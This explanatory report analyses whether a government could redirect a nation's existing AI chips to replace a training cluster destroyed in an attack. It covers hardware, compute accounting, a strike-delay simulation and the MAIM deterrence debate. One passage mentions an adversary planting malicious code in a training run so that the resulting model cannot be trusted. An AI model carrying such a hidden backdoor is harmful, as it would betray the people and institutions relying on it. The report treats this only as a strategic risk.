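# Redirecting a nation's existing AI chips to replace a destroyed training cluster

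## What is lost with a training cluster and how it could be replaced

Developers train the most capable AI models on training clusters, which are large groups of accelerators (chips for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) at one site, connected by a fast network so that they can train one model together. The largest clusters cost tens of billions of dollars. If an attack destroyed a country's leading cluster, the developer that relied on it could order new chips and wait. The state could also take over accelerators already in use elsewhere, in commercial clouds, companies' own data centers and the fleets that run AI models for users, and use them for training. How quickly redirecting these chips could restore frontier training (training at the level of the best current models) depends partly on the hardware and partly on the law.

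Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recount how Iran responded to the American and Israeli attack of February 2026 with missiles and drones, some of which hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Banks and payment platforms there lost digital services. Such services can often switch to servers elsewhere, but a frontier training run is harder to move because few other sites have enough of the right hardware.

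### What stands on the site

Colossus 2, a site owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, before SpaceX bought it), shows how large a training cluster can be. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, estimated in August 2026 that the site held Nvidia B200 and B300 chips with the computing power of about 1.11 million of Nvidia's older H100s. The capital cost came to $35.8 billion. The computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts, while San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

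The accelerators sit in servers, next to ordinary processors (CPUs) that feed them data, and the servers sit in racks. One rack of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs connected by copper links that carry 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, according to NVIDIA (2026). Engineers call such a tightly linked group a scale-up domain. A slower scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins the domains into a cluster. Other machines store the training data and saved copies of the model, and a few more schedule jobs and monitor for faults.

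A training cluster needs considerably more power than its accelerators draw. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for CPUs, switches and storage, a figure it derives from Nvidia's H100 servers. By that rule, 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts themselves and about 127 megawatts with the other equipment. Cooling and losses in the power supply add to that total.

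The building is nearly as specialized as the chips. According to Vogt and Kollars, an AI rack needs over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of CPUs. Newer systems use liquid piped to the chip to carry heat away, and many existing facilities may not be practical to convert. Epoch AI's cost model adds only 7 to 10% to the price of construction for liquid cooling, but the pipes, pumps and substations have to be in place before the racks can run. SpaceXAI got power to Colossus 2 quickly by setting up gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

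The reported chip total for a site can overstate the size of the training cluster there. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are within roughly 10 kilometers of each other and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. So a site with chips equivalent to a million H100s might not be able to train a single model on all of them.

A training cluster also depends on two groups of people. Technicians on site replace failed parts and keep the network and cooling running, while the developer's engineers, who mostly work elsewhere, run the training. The two groups often have different employers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Destroying a site would therefore probably spare most of the people who know how to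 train the model, though they would have to start again with another operator's technicians and machines.

### What can survive elsewhere

Destroying the site destroys its chips, network, cooling plant and substations. The model can survive because it consists of files, which can be stored elsewhere. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. It contains the weights and the running averages used to calculate further adjustments, so training can resume from that point. To resume, the developer also needs the training code and data.

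These files are quick to copy. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, has 671 billion weights, which take up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. A full checkpoint, at a typical 12 bytes per weight, takes up about 8 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can carry in eleven minutes. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about four bytes per token, takes up 60 terabytes and would need 80 minutes on the same link. The largest models may be several times bigger, and video takes up far more space than text, but copying would still take only hours or days.

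How much training is lost depends on whether recent copies of the model existed somewhere else. A developer that sent a checkpoint off site every day would lose at most a day of training, while one that kept every copy in the same building would have to start the run again, however many chips the state found for it. A model already on the market is fairly safe because its weights are stored on the servers that run it for users, usually at several sites. An unreleased model is more at risk, and its developer has a reason to keep few copies because each one has to be protected from theft.

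### Counting unlike chips

Any plan to replace a cluster has to compare chips of different makes and ages. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it by the peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers eight binary digits long) that a chip can perform per second:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

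The speeds are "dense" ones, so they exclude the speedup from skipping zeros, which is included in the higher figures on specification sheets. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed for chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. About 43,500 TPUv7s would match a lost cluster of 100,000 H100s.

Redirected chips with the same H100e total as the destroyed cluster would match its peak arithmetic speed, but not necessarily its memory capacity, memory speed or connections between chips, which the unit doesn't measure. The H100 and its successor, the H200, have the same peak speed, so each counts as one H100e. But the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141, as the tables in *Hardware Assumptions and Units* show, and the H200 reads its memory over 40% faster. The B200 has 180 gigabytes,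 according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Just holding DeepSeek-V3's weights at one byte each takes nine H100s, five H200s or four B200s. H100s commonly come eight to a server, so the weights don't quite fit on one server.

The distortion in H100e counts is much larger for running finished models. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) presents an index, built for Epoch AI, that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports the index's main results. Nvidia's GB300 has 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100 but roughly 25 times its capacity to serve AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Wiring alone accounts for a good part of such differences. GPUs of the same generation each serve about 1.9 times as much in linked groups of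 72 as in groups of eight. These are modeled estimates for one type of work, so the factor of 25 should not be applied to training. But they show that an H100e count is a poor measure of what a fleet can do unless the work is specified.

### Four kinds of work

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. The accelerators work in step. Each group computes how the weights should change based on its share of a batch of data, then all the groups average their results over the network and update their copies of the model. This repeats many thousands of times, and one slow or broken part can delay the rest. Pretraining therefore needs a great many similar chips on a very good network. With those, it scales well. In the 2026 round of MLPerf, the industry's standard speed tests, NVIDIA reported that efficiency stayed above 97% on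 DeepSeek-V3 when it went from 256 of its newest GPUs to 1,024, though the run lasted only minutes and was a small fraction of frontier size.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is the same work as answering users. Separate groups of chips can do this work if they receive updated weights often enough and send their results back. Reinforcement learning therefore has the hardware needs of both training and answering users. Nvidia's newest GPU was twice as fast as the GB300 on the DeepSeek-V3 test but only 1.4 times as fast on the reinforcement learning test. The two tests used different models and different numbers of GPUs, so the kind of work cannot explain the whole gap. Across all seven tests, the newer chip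 was between 1.4 and 2 times as fast, so no single conversion rate between the two chips can be right for every test.

Developers use research experiments as trial runs to find out what is worth doing at full scale. Most experiments are much smaller than the final run and independent of one another, so they are the easiest part of a developer's work to spread across whatever clusters are free. Losing them would do damage more slowly, because developers would make worse decisions about the next model.

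Inference, the running of finished models, is even easier to split up because each user's request is independent of the others. Each copy of the model needs enough closely linked chips to hold it, but a fleet can consist of thousands of such groups in different cities. To produce each new token, the chips read a large part of the weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Storage can matter a lot too. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius gave an eight-GPU server a shared pool of flash storage for the earlier parts of its conversations. The server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as when it relied on the chips' own memory. WEKA sells such storage, so the setup may have favored it. Still, operators can equip an inference fleet very well for its purpose without making it any better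 at pretraining.

On the index's figures, each GB300 that a state moves from inference to training adds 2.5 H100e of peak training speed and removes the serving capacity of 25 H100s, compared with one H100e added and one H100 of serving capacity removed for each H100 moved. For the same gain in peak training speed, taking new chips therefore removes about ten times as much serving capacity as taking old ones, but the new chips are also the ones a frontier developer would most like to have.

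### Four ways to recover

Redirecting another cluster in place looks like the quickest option. The chips stay where they are, with their power, cooling, network and technicians. The previous user's jobs stop, and the new user loads its code, data and latest checkpoint and tests the machines. Ownership does not have to change. For example, Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, which xAI launched in 2024, as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic. This option requires another cluster that is large enough, and redirecting it displaces its current user.

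If no surviving cluster is large enough, several could share one training run, keeping their hardware in place and exchanging results over long-distance links. These links are far slower than the network inside a building, so the developer has to use training methods that require only infrequent communication between sites, or accept that chips will sit idle waiting for data. Slow links slow reinforcement learning and research experiments less than they slow pretraining.

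A state could also gather accelerators from many places and install them as a single cluster at a new site. Every chip would be out of use during the move, and the state would need a building with the power and liquid cooling for racks of over 100 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI, even factory-new hardware can take weeks or months to go from delivery to a working cluster. With used equipment, the state would first have to get it out of the old building in working order.

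The last option is to wait for newly made chips, and the other three need to be faster than this. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) relays Taiwanese supply-chain reports from November 2026 that put the wait at 26 to 40 weeks for a new order of B300s and 14 to 26 weeks for the rack-scale GB300. Nvidia is paying its suppliers to build extra production capacity, which should shorten these waits, but it will arrive from 2027 through 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026).

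Those waits apply to a buyer who joins the back of the queue. Factories are already shipping chips to customers who ordered earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 2 million H100e, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2. A government that could divert such deliveries would wait much less. Without that power, it could fall behind the largest data centers while it waited, even if every order arrived on time. The record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace held, the record would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 during the 26 to 40 weeks of a B300 order, before installation began.

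## Two views on whether redirected chips undo a strike

Since 2025, writers on AI deterrence have disagreed about how long destroying a country's AI hardware would set it back. Threatening to destroy a rival's data centers is a weak deterrent if the rival could resume training within weeks. Some argue that a government could make up for much of the loss by giving the surviving chips to its leading developer. Others argue that AI infrastructure is so expensive, exposed and slow to replace that destroying it would cause a significant delay.

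### A simulation of strikes and recovery

A simulation published in 2026 quantifies the first view by estimating how much losing hardware would delay the United States and China in reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The simulated losses are much larger than one cluster. Even the mildest attack on data centers removes half of a country's AI computing power.

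The simulation measures progress in effective compute:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency of the training methods

If researchers find a method that reaches the same ability with half the operations, effective compute doubles even if the country has no more chips. Finding such methods takes experiments, which also need chips. Losing chips therefore slows both training and the research that makes training more efficient. The simulation sets a target for effective compute and calculates when a country would reach it, first with all its chips and then with some removed. The delay is the difference between the two dates.

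The simulation bases compute growth without a strike on Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or by a factor of about 2.25 a year. This combines a factor of 1.35 from better chips with a factor of 1.65 from making more of them, multiplied together. The model of how compute speeds up software research also comes from the AI 2027 team, as do the two targets, superintelligence and an AI researcher better than any human. The simulation distributes chips across sites using Epoch AI's data on large clusters. Those data are sparse for China, so the simulation takes China's share from estimates of supply and demand by Zakaria and Corvino. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute and drops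 to 9% by the date of the strike, because the simulation assumes that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access.

The scenarios differ in how much installed compute the country loses, whether it also loses its supply of new chips, and whether the attacks continue.

Losing between 50 and 90% of installed compute in a single attack makes very little difference to the timeline because the stock grows so quickly. Suppose a country's stock grows at the rate Dean projects for the world, from 40 units at the end of 2026 to 100 a year later. Destroying 90% at the end of 2026 leaves 4 units. If the 60 units due in 2027 still arrive, the country ends that year with 64, which it would otherwise have reached around midsummer. It will have done only about half the computing it had planned for 2027, but its stock will be no more than about six months behind.

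Losing the supply of new chips while the installed ones survive causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But cutting off the supply works only if it happens early. A country close to superintelligence already has most of the chips it needs, so losing later deliveries hardly matters.

Losing both installed and new chips makes the delay last longer but does not raise its peak much, since a country without its installed chips depends on the new ones for longer. The most severe scenario removes 90% of installed compute and then 90% of whatever comes online each month. This is far more effective than any single blow because extra compute has diminishing returns in research, so the last chips a country loses were contributing much more than the first.

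No scenario delayed a country by more than three years when the attack came in the final year before superintelligence. For attacks in general, the author's rule of thumb is a delay of one to five years. Both figures assume the government is determined to keep racing and to pay for the data centers it had planned. The author expects that an attack would scare private investors and insurers, and leaves open whether the state would step in.

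### What centralization adds

The delays shrink sharply when the government concentrates the country's surviving compute in the leading company. In this version of the simulation, the company receives nine-tenths of that compute and nine-tenths of any built afterwards. It stops serving customers and uses all of its compute for training, experiments and AI systems that do research. If the transfer happens in the same month as an attack on both installed chips and chip supply, it nearly cancels the attack's effect. If the attack reduces only the supply of new chips, the company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

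A simplified calculation shows why the effect is so large. Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 the leading American company will have about a fifth of the world's AI compute and American users as a whole about three-quarters, so the leader will have roughly a quarter of the national total. The simulation assumes that the leader uses 37% of its compute on inference for customers, which leaves 63% of that quarter, or about 16% of the national total, for research and training. With nine-tenths of the national total, the company would have 5.7 times as much compute for that work.

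Most of that gain comes from other companies' chips. Seizing them multiplies the leader's holdings by 3.6, and ending service to its own customers multiplies the part available for research by a further 1.6. The second step is much easier because it doesn't require seizing chips. A developer that has lost its training cluster can move its own inference chips to research by closing its service to the public, subject to its contracts with customers and cloud providers. If it lost every research chip and kept every inference chip, it could replace 59% of the lost research compute, measured in H100e.

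How much a government can add therefore depends on how much the leader already has. The figures below apply the simulation's rules to leaders of different sizes, with nine-tenths transferred and 37% of the leader's chips serving customers.

| Leader's share of national compute before the strike | Research compute after centralization, if nothing is destroyed | National loss that would cancel the gain |
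|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 times as much | 93% |
| 25% | 5.7 times as much | 82.5% |
| 50% | 2.9 times as much | 65% |

The 37% figure for compute spent on customers matters less than the leader's share of national compute, and it may be too high. Dean expected the leading company to spend 28% of its compute on customers in 2026 and 13% by the end of 2027, as research became the better use of its chips. The customer share also shrinks in the simulation, to about 9%. At that level, a leader with a quarter of national compute would gain a factor of 4 instead of 5.7.

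A shortage of chips is unlikely to be the obstacle to replacing a single leading cluster. Even if a strike destroyed all of the leading company's compute, a quarter of the nation's total, redirecting nine-tenths of the remainder would give the company more than four times the compute it had used for research and training.

But a government can gather its existing chips only once. Dean puts the growth of the leading company's compute at 3.4 times a year, and at that rate a 5.7-fold increase equals about 17 months of growth. If all deliveries stopped on the day of the transfer, the company would have more compute than it otherwise would have had for about 17 months, and then fall steadily further behind.

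### The case that destruction buys time

The second view comes from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a doctrine that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They expect that a state which sees a rival bidding for sole control of superintelligence will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that both sides will hold back because they know this. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff, but MAIM works by stopping the project rather than retaliating for an attack.

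*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a defence of the deterrence doctrine, argues that frontier AI projects are vulnerable. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The data centers are so large, and give off so much heat, that a developer cannot easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and effort that a developer in a race would rather spend on its models.

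These arguments concern how hard it is to shelter a cluster and to buy another one. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss a government taking over the surviving chips or estimate how much time that would save. The supply argument applies directly to waiting for new chips. Accelerators already running in other companies' buildings need no delivery, and a blockade does not remove them.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope the doctrine will forestall destabilizing projects for "some years", until states can agree on a system of verification. They also argue that the threat of a strike is useful even against a state that races regardless, since that state has to spend resources on protection and may avoid the riskiest methods. A delay of one to five years would serve these purposes quite well. In the simulation paper, the same delay counts as a failure because it cannot hold a determined state back indefinitely.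 Apart from centralization, the two sides disagree less about the length of the delay than about its usefulness. Their main disagreement is over whether centralizing existing chips would cut the delay to a few months, which would be of little use to either side.

Two reviews of the doctrine also consider whether a state could recover from sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would probably slow a project without ending it. A developer can resume a disrupted training run from its last good checkpoint. Hardware is hard to disable completely when it is of different makes and belongs to several operators. In the tabletop exercises the author had seen, in which players act out an AI race between the United States and China, espionage, cyberattacks and bombing had never halted AI development.

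The exercises are weak evidence of how long a restart would take, because they record only what the participants found plausible. MIRI itself calls them a limited sample. The point about varied hardware is better. A fleet of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips under half a dozen operators is likely to survive in part, but the same mix of chips and operators makes it awkward to turn into one training cluster.

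Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the doctrine into three claims: that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, that it would then attack American AI development, and that the United States would back down. He puts their probabilities at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each conditional on the claims before it, or about 25% for all three. The second claim counts as true only if the attacks delay American development by at least six months. If redirected chips could get the leading developer training again in three months, an attack might destroy its cluster completely without causing that much delay.

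Delaney notes that the United States might carry on in hardened underground sites or by training across several locations. But he adds that compute is now concentrated, and that better protection would take money and time, during which China could catch up. On balance, he expects that a determined China could disrupt American development fairly effectively even without nuclear weapons. He also raises a problem that extra chips cannot solve. If China planted malicious code in an American training run, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might be unable to trust the model for military work. A developer that resumed from a saved copy would first have to make sure the copy was clean.

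The two camps are in contact. Delaney mentored the simulation's author, and Khoja commented on the simulation. None of this work measures how long it takes to repurpose another company's cluster.

### State centralization in the AI 2027 forecasts

The simulation takes much of its picture of the future from the AI 2027 team, but in that team's forecasts a weaker power centralizes its compute in peacetime, to catch up. Dean expects China to keep a roughly constant 12 or 13% of the world's AI compute and to combine it into a single national effort, with 90% of that compute going to developing general AI by the end of 2027.

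AI Futures Project's *why america wins* gives slightly different figures. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and starts concentrating it in 2026, until one project holds 10% of the world total. American compute stays spread among companies, but ordinary commercial growth may raise the leading company's share to between 15 and 20% of the world total. The paper concludes that the United States keeps a modest lead, and treats this as a cautious estimate because it assumes that China centralizes almost all of its compute and the United States almost none.

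The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also expects China to centralize its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes chips brought together in one place, in clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more, large enough for at least one Chinese developer to come close to the American ones. A government could have met the simulation's rule without creating such a cluster, by assigning one company the right to use chips in fifty buildings.

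These forecasts also imply that a country which centralizes its compute early has less left to redirect after a strike. If China's national project already held two-thirds of the country's compute, raising that to nine-tenths would increase its share by only about a third. The leading American project would start with a quarter, so the same move would multiply its share by 3.6. The scattered American fleet looks inefficient in peacetime, but it leaves a larger reserve to draw on after an attack. China might still move faster, because a single project that already runs most of the country's chips can reassign them without negotiating.

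### What the fast recovery assumes

The near-complete recovery in the simulation depends on the transfer happening in the month of the strike. By comparison, Dean spreads China's peacetime centralization over a period ending in late 2027. Moving another user's jobs off a cluster and getting a new developer's training to run on it takes time even when everyone cooperates. A leader that has lost all its chips loses a month of work for each month before the new ones are usable. A six-month transfer would by itself produce the delay in Delaney's definition, however many chips arrived.

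The same assumption leaves out legal delays. In the simulation, the government decides to take nine-tenths of the country's AI chips and the leading company has them within weeks, with no time allowed for drafting orders, settling compensation or fighting injunctions. The stated defence of this rule is political: after an attack on the homeland, commandeering compute that has no military use would not be outlandish. That may well be right about public opinion, but it leaves open whether a cloud company would have to hand over its machines before a court had heard its objections.

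Redirected chips may also be unable to work together. Dean adds up the processing speed of all chips at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, and the simulation uses that total. But in the same forecast, he estimated that OpenAI used about 250,000 H100s on average during 2024 and had only about 100,000 in a single cluster. The rest came from at least three providers, and he thought it unlikely that the sites were connected well enough for a larger training run. If a company could not combine chips it had chosen and rented itself, a government should not expect to combine whatever chips it seizes.

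The simulation treats all chips alike, which is a serious flaw if the strike interrupts the pretraining of a new model, but a fairly small one if the developer has already finished pretraining and stored the result elsewhere. Pretraining is the work that most needs a single large cluster. In Dean's breakdown of the leading company's compute, its share falls from 24% in 2024 to 16% in 2026 and 1% by the end of 2027, when the company is refining a model it has already pretrained. By then, 35% goes to experiments and 22% to generating training data, both of which can run on separate clusters. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, and it assumes the very rapid progress of the AI 2027 scenario.

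Paying for new chips is a less obvious difficulty. In the simulation, the country keeps building data centers as planned while its leading developer stops serving customers. Dean projects that the developer will take in $45 billion and spend $40 billion on compute in 2026, rising to $140 billion and $100 billion in 2027. Without customers, it would lose the income that pays for its next chips. Other companies would lose nine-tenths of their AI chips and much of their reason to order more. The government could pay instead, but it would have to find the money quickly, since the recovery relies on new chips as well as old ones.

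The simulation also follows the leading company, but a country may not need that company to recover. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 OpenAI, his example of a leader, will be using 20% of the world's AI compute to develop general AI, compared with 16% for Google and 12% for xAI. Many of the chips a government would seize would therefore already be doing frontier work for a competitor. They are suitable because they are likely to be recent chips in large clusters, but redirecting them stops one frontier project to restart another. If the competitor was three months behind and had lost nothing, leaving it alone would set the country back about three months, so a transfer that took longer would be a mistake. Taking a competitor's chips makes more sense if the leader was well ahead, or if its people and surviving model could achieve much more with them than the competitor could.

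Diminishing returns weaken all of these objections slightly. Because the last chips added contribute least, a developer that received only half of the compute the simulation predicts would lose much less than half of the benefit. For the same reason, 5.7 times the compute does not speed up research 5.7 times. The simulation's rate of diminishing returns is a guess about how AI research will go, and the length of every simulated delay depends on it.

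### The points in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence on hardware, operations and law can narrow:

1. **How much compute lies outside the leader's hands, and what is it doing?** If the leader uses a quarter of the nation's AI chips, there is plenty to redirect. If it uses most of them, or if the rest are old or scattered in small groups, the reserve is thin.
2. **How quickly can a working cluster change hands?** The first view needs an answer in weeks. At six months, the strike has caused a substantial delay even if the transfer then goes perfectly.
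3. **What part of the surviving fleet can train one model together?** After a loss of half the nation's compute, a leader that used to have a quarter of it would need about 35% of the redirected chips to be usable to regain its old level. For research experiments that is a modest requirement. For a large pretraining run, what counts is the size of the biggest group of chips that can work in step.
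4. **Would moving scattered chips to one site help?** It could turn many small groups into a large cluster, but new chips may arrive first.
5. **How soon can the government compel a transfer?** The power to put one customer ahead of another is different from the power to take nine-tenths of an industry's equipment, and the owners can be expected to resist the second much harder.
6. **Do new chips keep coming?** If they do, even very large losses fade within a year or two and redirected chips only have to cover the gap. If a blockade or an attack has stopped them, the surviving fleet is all the country has, and every chip that fails leaves it smaller.

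## How many chips there are and what they are doing now

The United States has many times more AI chips than it would need to replace one training cluster. A cluster of 1 million H100 equivalents, roughly the size of Colossus 2, will probably make up 3 or 4% of the AI compute running in the country at the end of 2026. But nearly all of the rest already has users, and the published estimates mostly give companies' total holdings rather than the individual clusters a government would have to choose from.

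### Chips sold and chips running

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That estimate is based mostly on chipmakers' revenue, which they record when they deliver chips to the immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Some of the chips sold were therefore not yet running. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, those running at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. If they take six months, the figure was about 12 million.

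There is little evidence on the real lag. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. But according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems by months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received them.

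The sales figures also have wide margins of error. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the total, most of the 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. The database covers only the largest chip designers and does not subtract retired chips. Retirements make little difference so far, because the stock has grown so fast that most chips are less than two years old.

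Recent shipments and their growth rate allow a rough projection of the total to the end of 2026. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, which was 65.5% of the total for the leading chip designers, so together they shipped about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter.

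| Quarter | Shipped (million H100e) | Total sold by the end of the quarter (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.7 | 26 |
| Q2 2026 | 7.1 | 33 |
| Q3 2026 | 9.0 | 42 |
| Q4 2026 | 11.3 | 53 |

Assuming the same lags of one and two quarters, between 33 and 42 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026. Another 11 to 20 million would be in transit, in storage or awaiting installation.

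The projection fits the newest data fairly well. Google's TPUs made up 22% of shipments in the last quarter of 2025. If their share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, when TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e, the industry shipped about 9.3 million, close to the 9.0 million in the table. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's AI compute grew 2.6 times in a year, which would turn 20 million into 52 million. Both checks use much of the same sales data as the projection, so they are not independent of it. Growth may be slowing, although the evidence is not statistically significant.

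### Chips in the country and chips owned by its companies

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 71% figure doesn't measure the share of the world's chips located in the United States, because American companies also build data centers abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

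Customs records better show where the chips are. Using these and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States. The five companies' share is almost the same, but only by coincidence. Applying the 72% to the chips in use gives 9 to 12 million H100e in the country at the end of 2025 and 24 to 30 million at the end of 2026. This assumes that installation takes as long in the United States as elsewhere and that new chips keep going to the same places as old ones.

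The two measures differ more for China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while about 10% of compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably accounts for some of the gap, but the two estimates use different data and cover different periods, so the gap can't be used to estimate how much compute was smuggled.

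If China has a tenth of the projected world total, it will have 3.3 to 4.2 million H100e at the end of 2026, and losing 1 million would remove about a quarter of them. But Chinese clusters may be much smaller than that. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, or some 78,000 H100e. That is around 2% of the projected Chinese fleet, so a country with fewer chips may not have to give up a larger share of them to replace one cluster.

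### Who uses the compute

At the end of 2025, the five American developers with the most compute were using about 6.1 million H100e. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover compute used for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
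| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The five developers' total is 38% of the world's running compute if 16 million H100e were in use, and 51% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half. It has no full breakdown of the rest, but the likely users include smaller language model developers, companies running models that anyone can download, and operators of image, audio, biology and recommendation systems.

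OpenAI, the largest user, had 15 to 20% of the compute in the United States, if all of its chips were there. Under the strike simulation's rules for centralization, giving a leader of that size 90% of the nation's compute would multiply its research compute by 7 to 9. The gain will probably be smaller by the end of 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to quadruple again during the year, to about 7 million H100e. That would be 23 to 30% of the projected American fleet and would reduce the gain to a factor of 5 or 6.

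If the leading developers keep expanding their compute faster than the industry does, the reserve held by others will shrink as a share of the total. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with a fifth of the world's compute and expand it a third faster each year than the world does. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

### How long a training run takes

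The number of chips a developer needs depends on whether it wants to finish one model or restore its whole research program. For a single run:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a developer gets 100,000 H100s, runs them at 40% utilization and needs 10^26 operations. An H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 990 trillion in 16-bit, which is more precise. In 16-bit, the cluster performs 100,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and finishes in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. In 8-bit, it finishes in 15 days. If the developer reached only 20% utilization because the cluster was unfamiliar, both times would double.

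A run of that size is about five times as large as GPT-4's training run, which outside estimates put at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. The 100,000 H100s are less than half a percent of the projected American fleet, but if they could all work on one run, they could repeat GPT-4's training in about six days.

Some later models took far more computation to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in its published summary, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The same 100,000 chips would need nearly five months to do that many in 16-bit arithmetic, long enough to make a bigger cluster worthwhile.

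Developers also need compute for more than final training runs. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. With 1 million H100e, a developer can do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. A developer that lost a cluster of that size and received 100,000 H100s as a replacement might finish its next model on time, but it would have to drop most of the experiments meant to improve the model after that.

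### What share of the fleet replaces a lost cluster

Suppose the United States loses a cluster of 1 million H100e at the end of 2026. If 24 to 30 million H100e were running in the country before the loss, 23 to 29 million are left, and the government would have to redirect 3.4 to 4.4% of them to replace the whole cluster. A year earlier, the same loss would have required redirecting 10 to 13% of the surviving chips.

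These percentages compare peak speed. If poor networks or small memories made the redirected chips only half as useful for training, the government would need twice as many, or 7 to 9% of the fleet. That is still a small share, so the size of the fleet matters less than whether the government can find enough of these chips in large clusters and whose work it would have to stop.

### Where the chips would come from

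Rival developers have the most suitable clusters. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025 and added around 200,000 in the first half of 2026. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. A government could replace much of a lost cluster by dealing with one or two such owners. OpenAI's compute was less concentrated in 2025. Abilene, the only operating campus of its Stargate program, was less powerful than the Indiana site, so most of OpenAI's chips must have been elsewhere.

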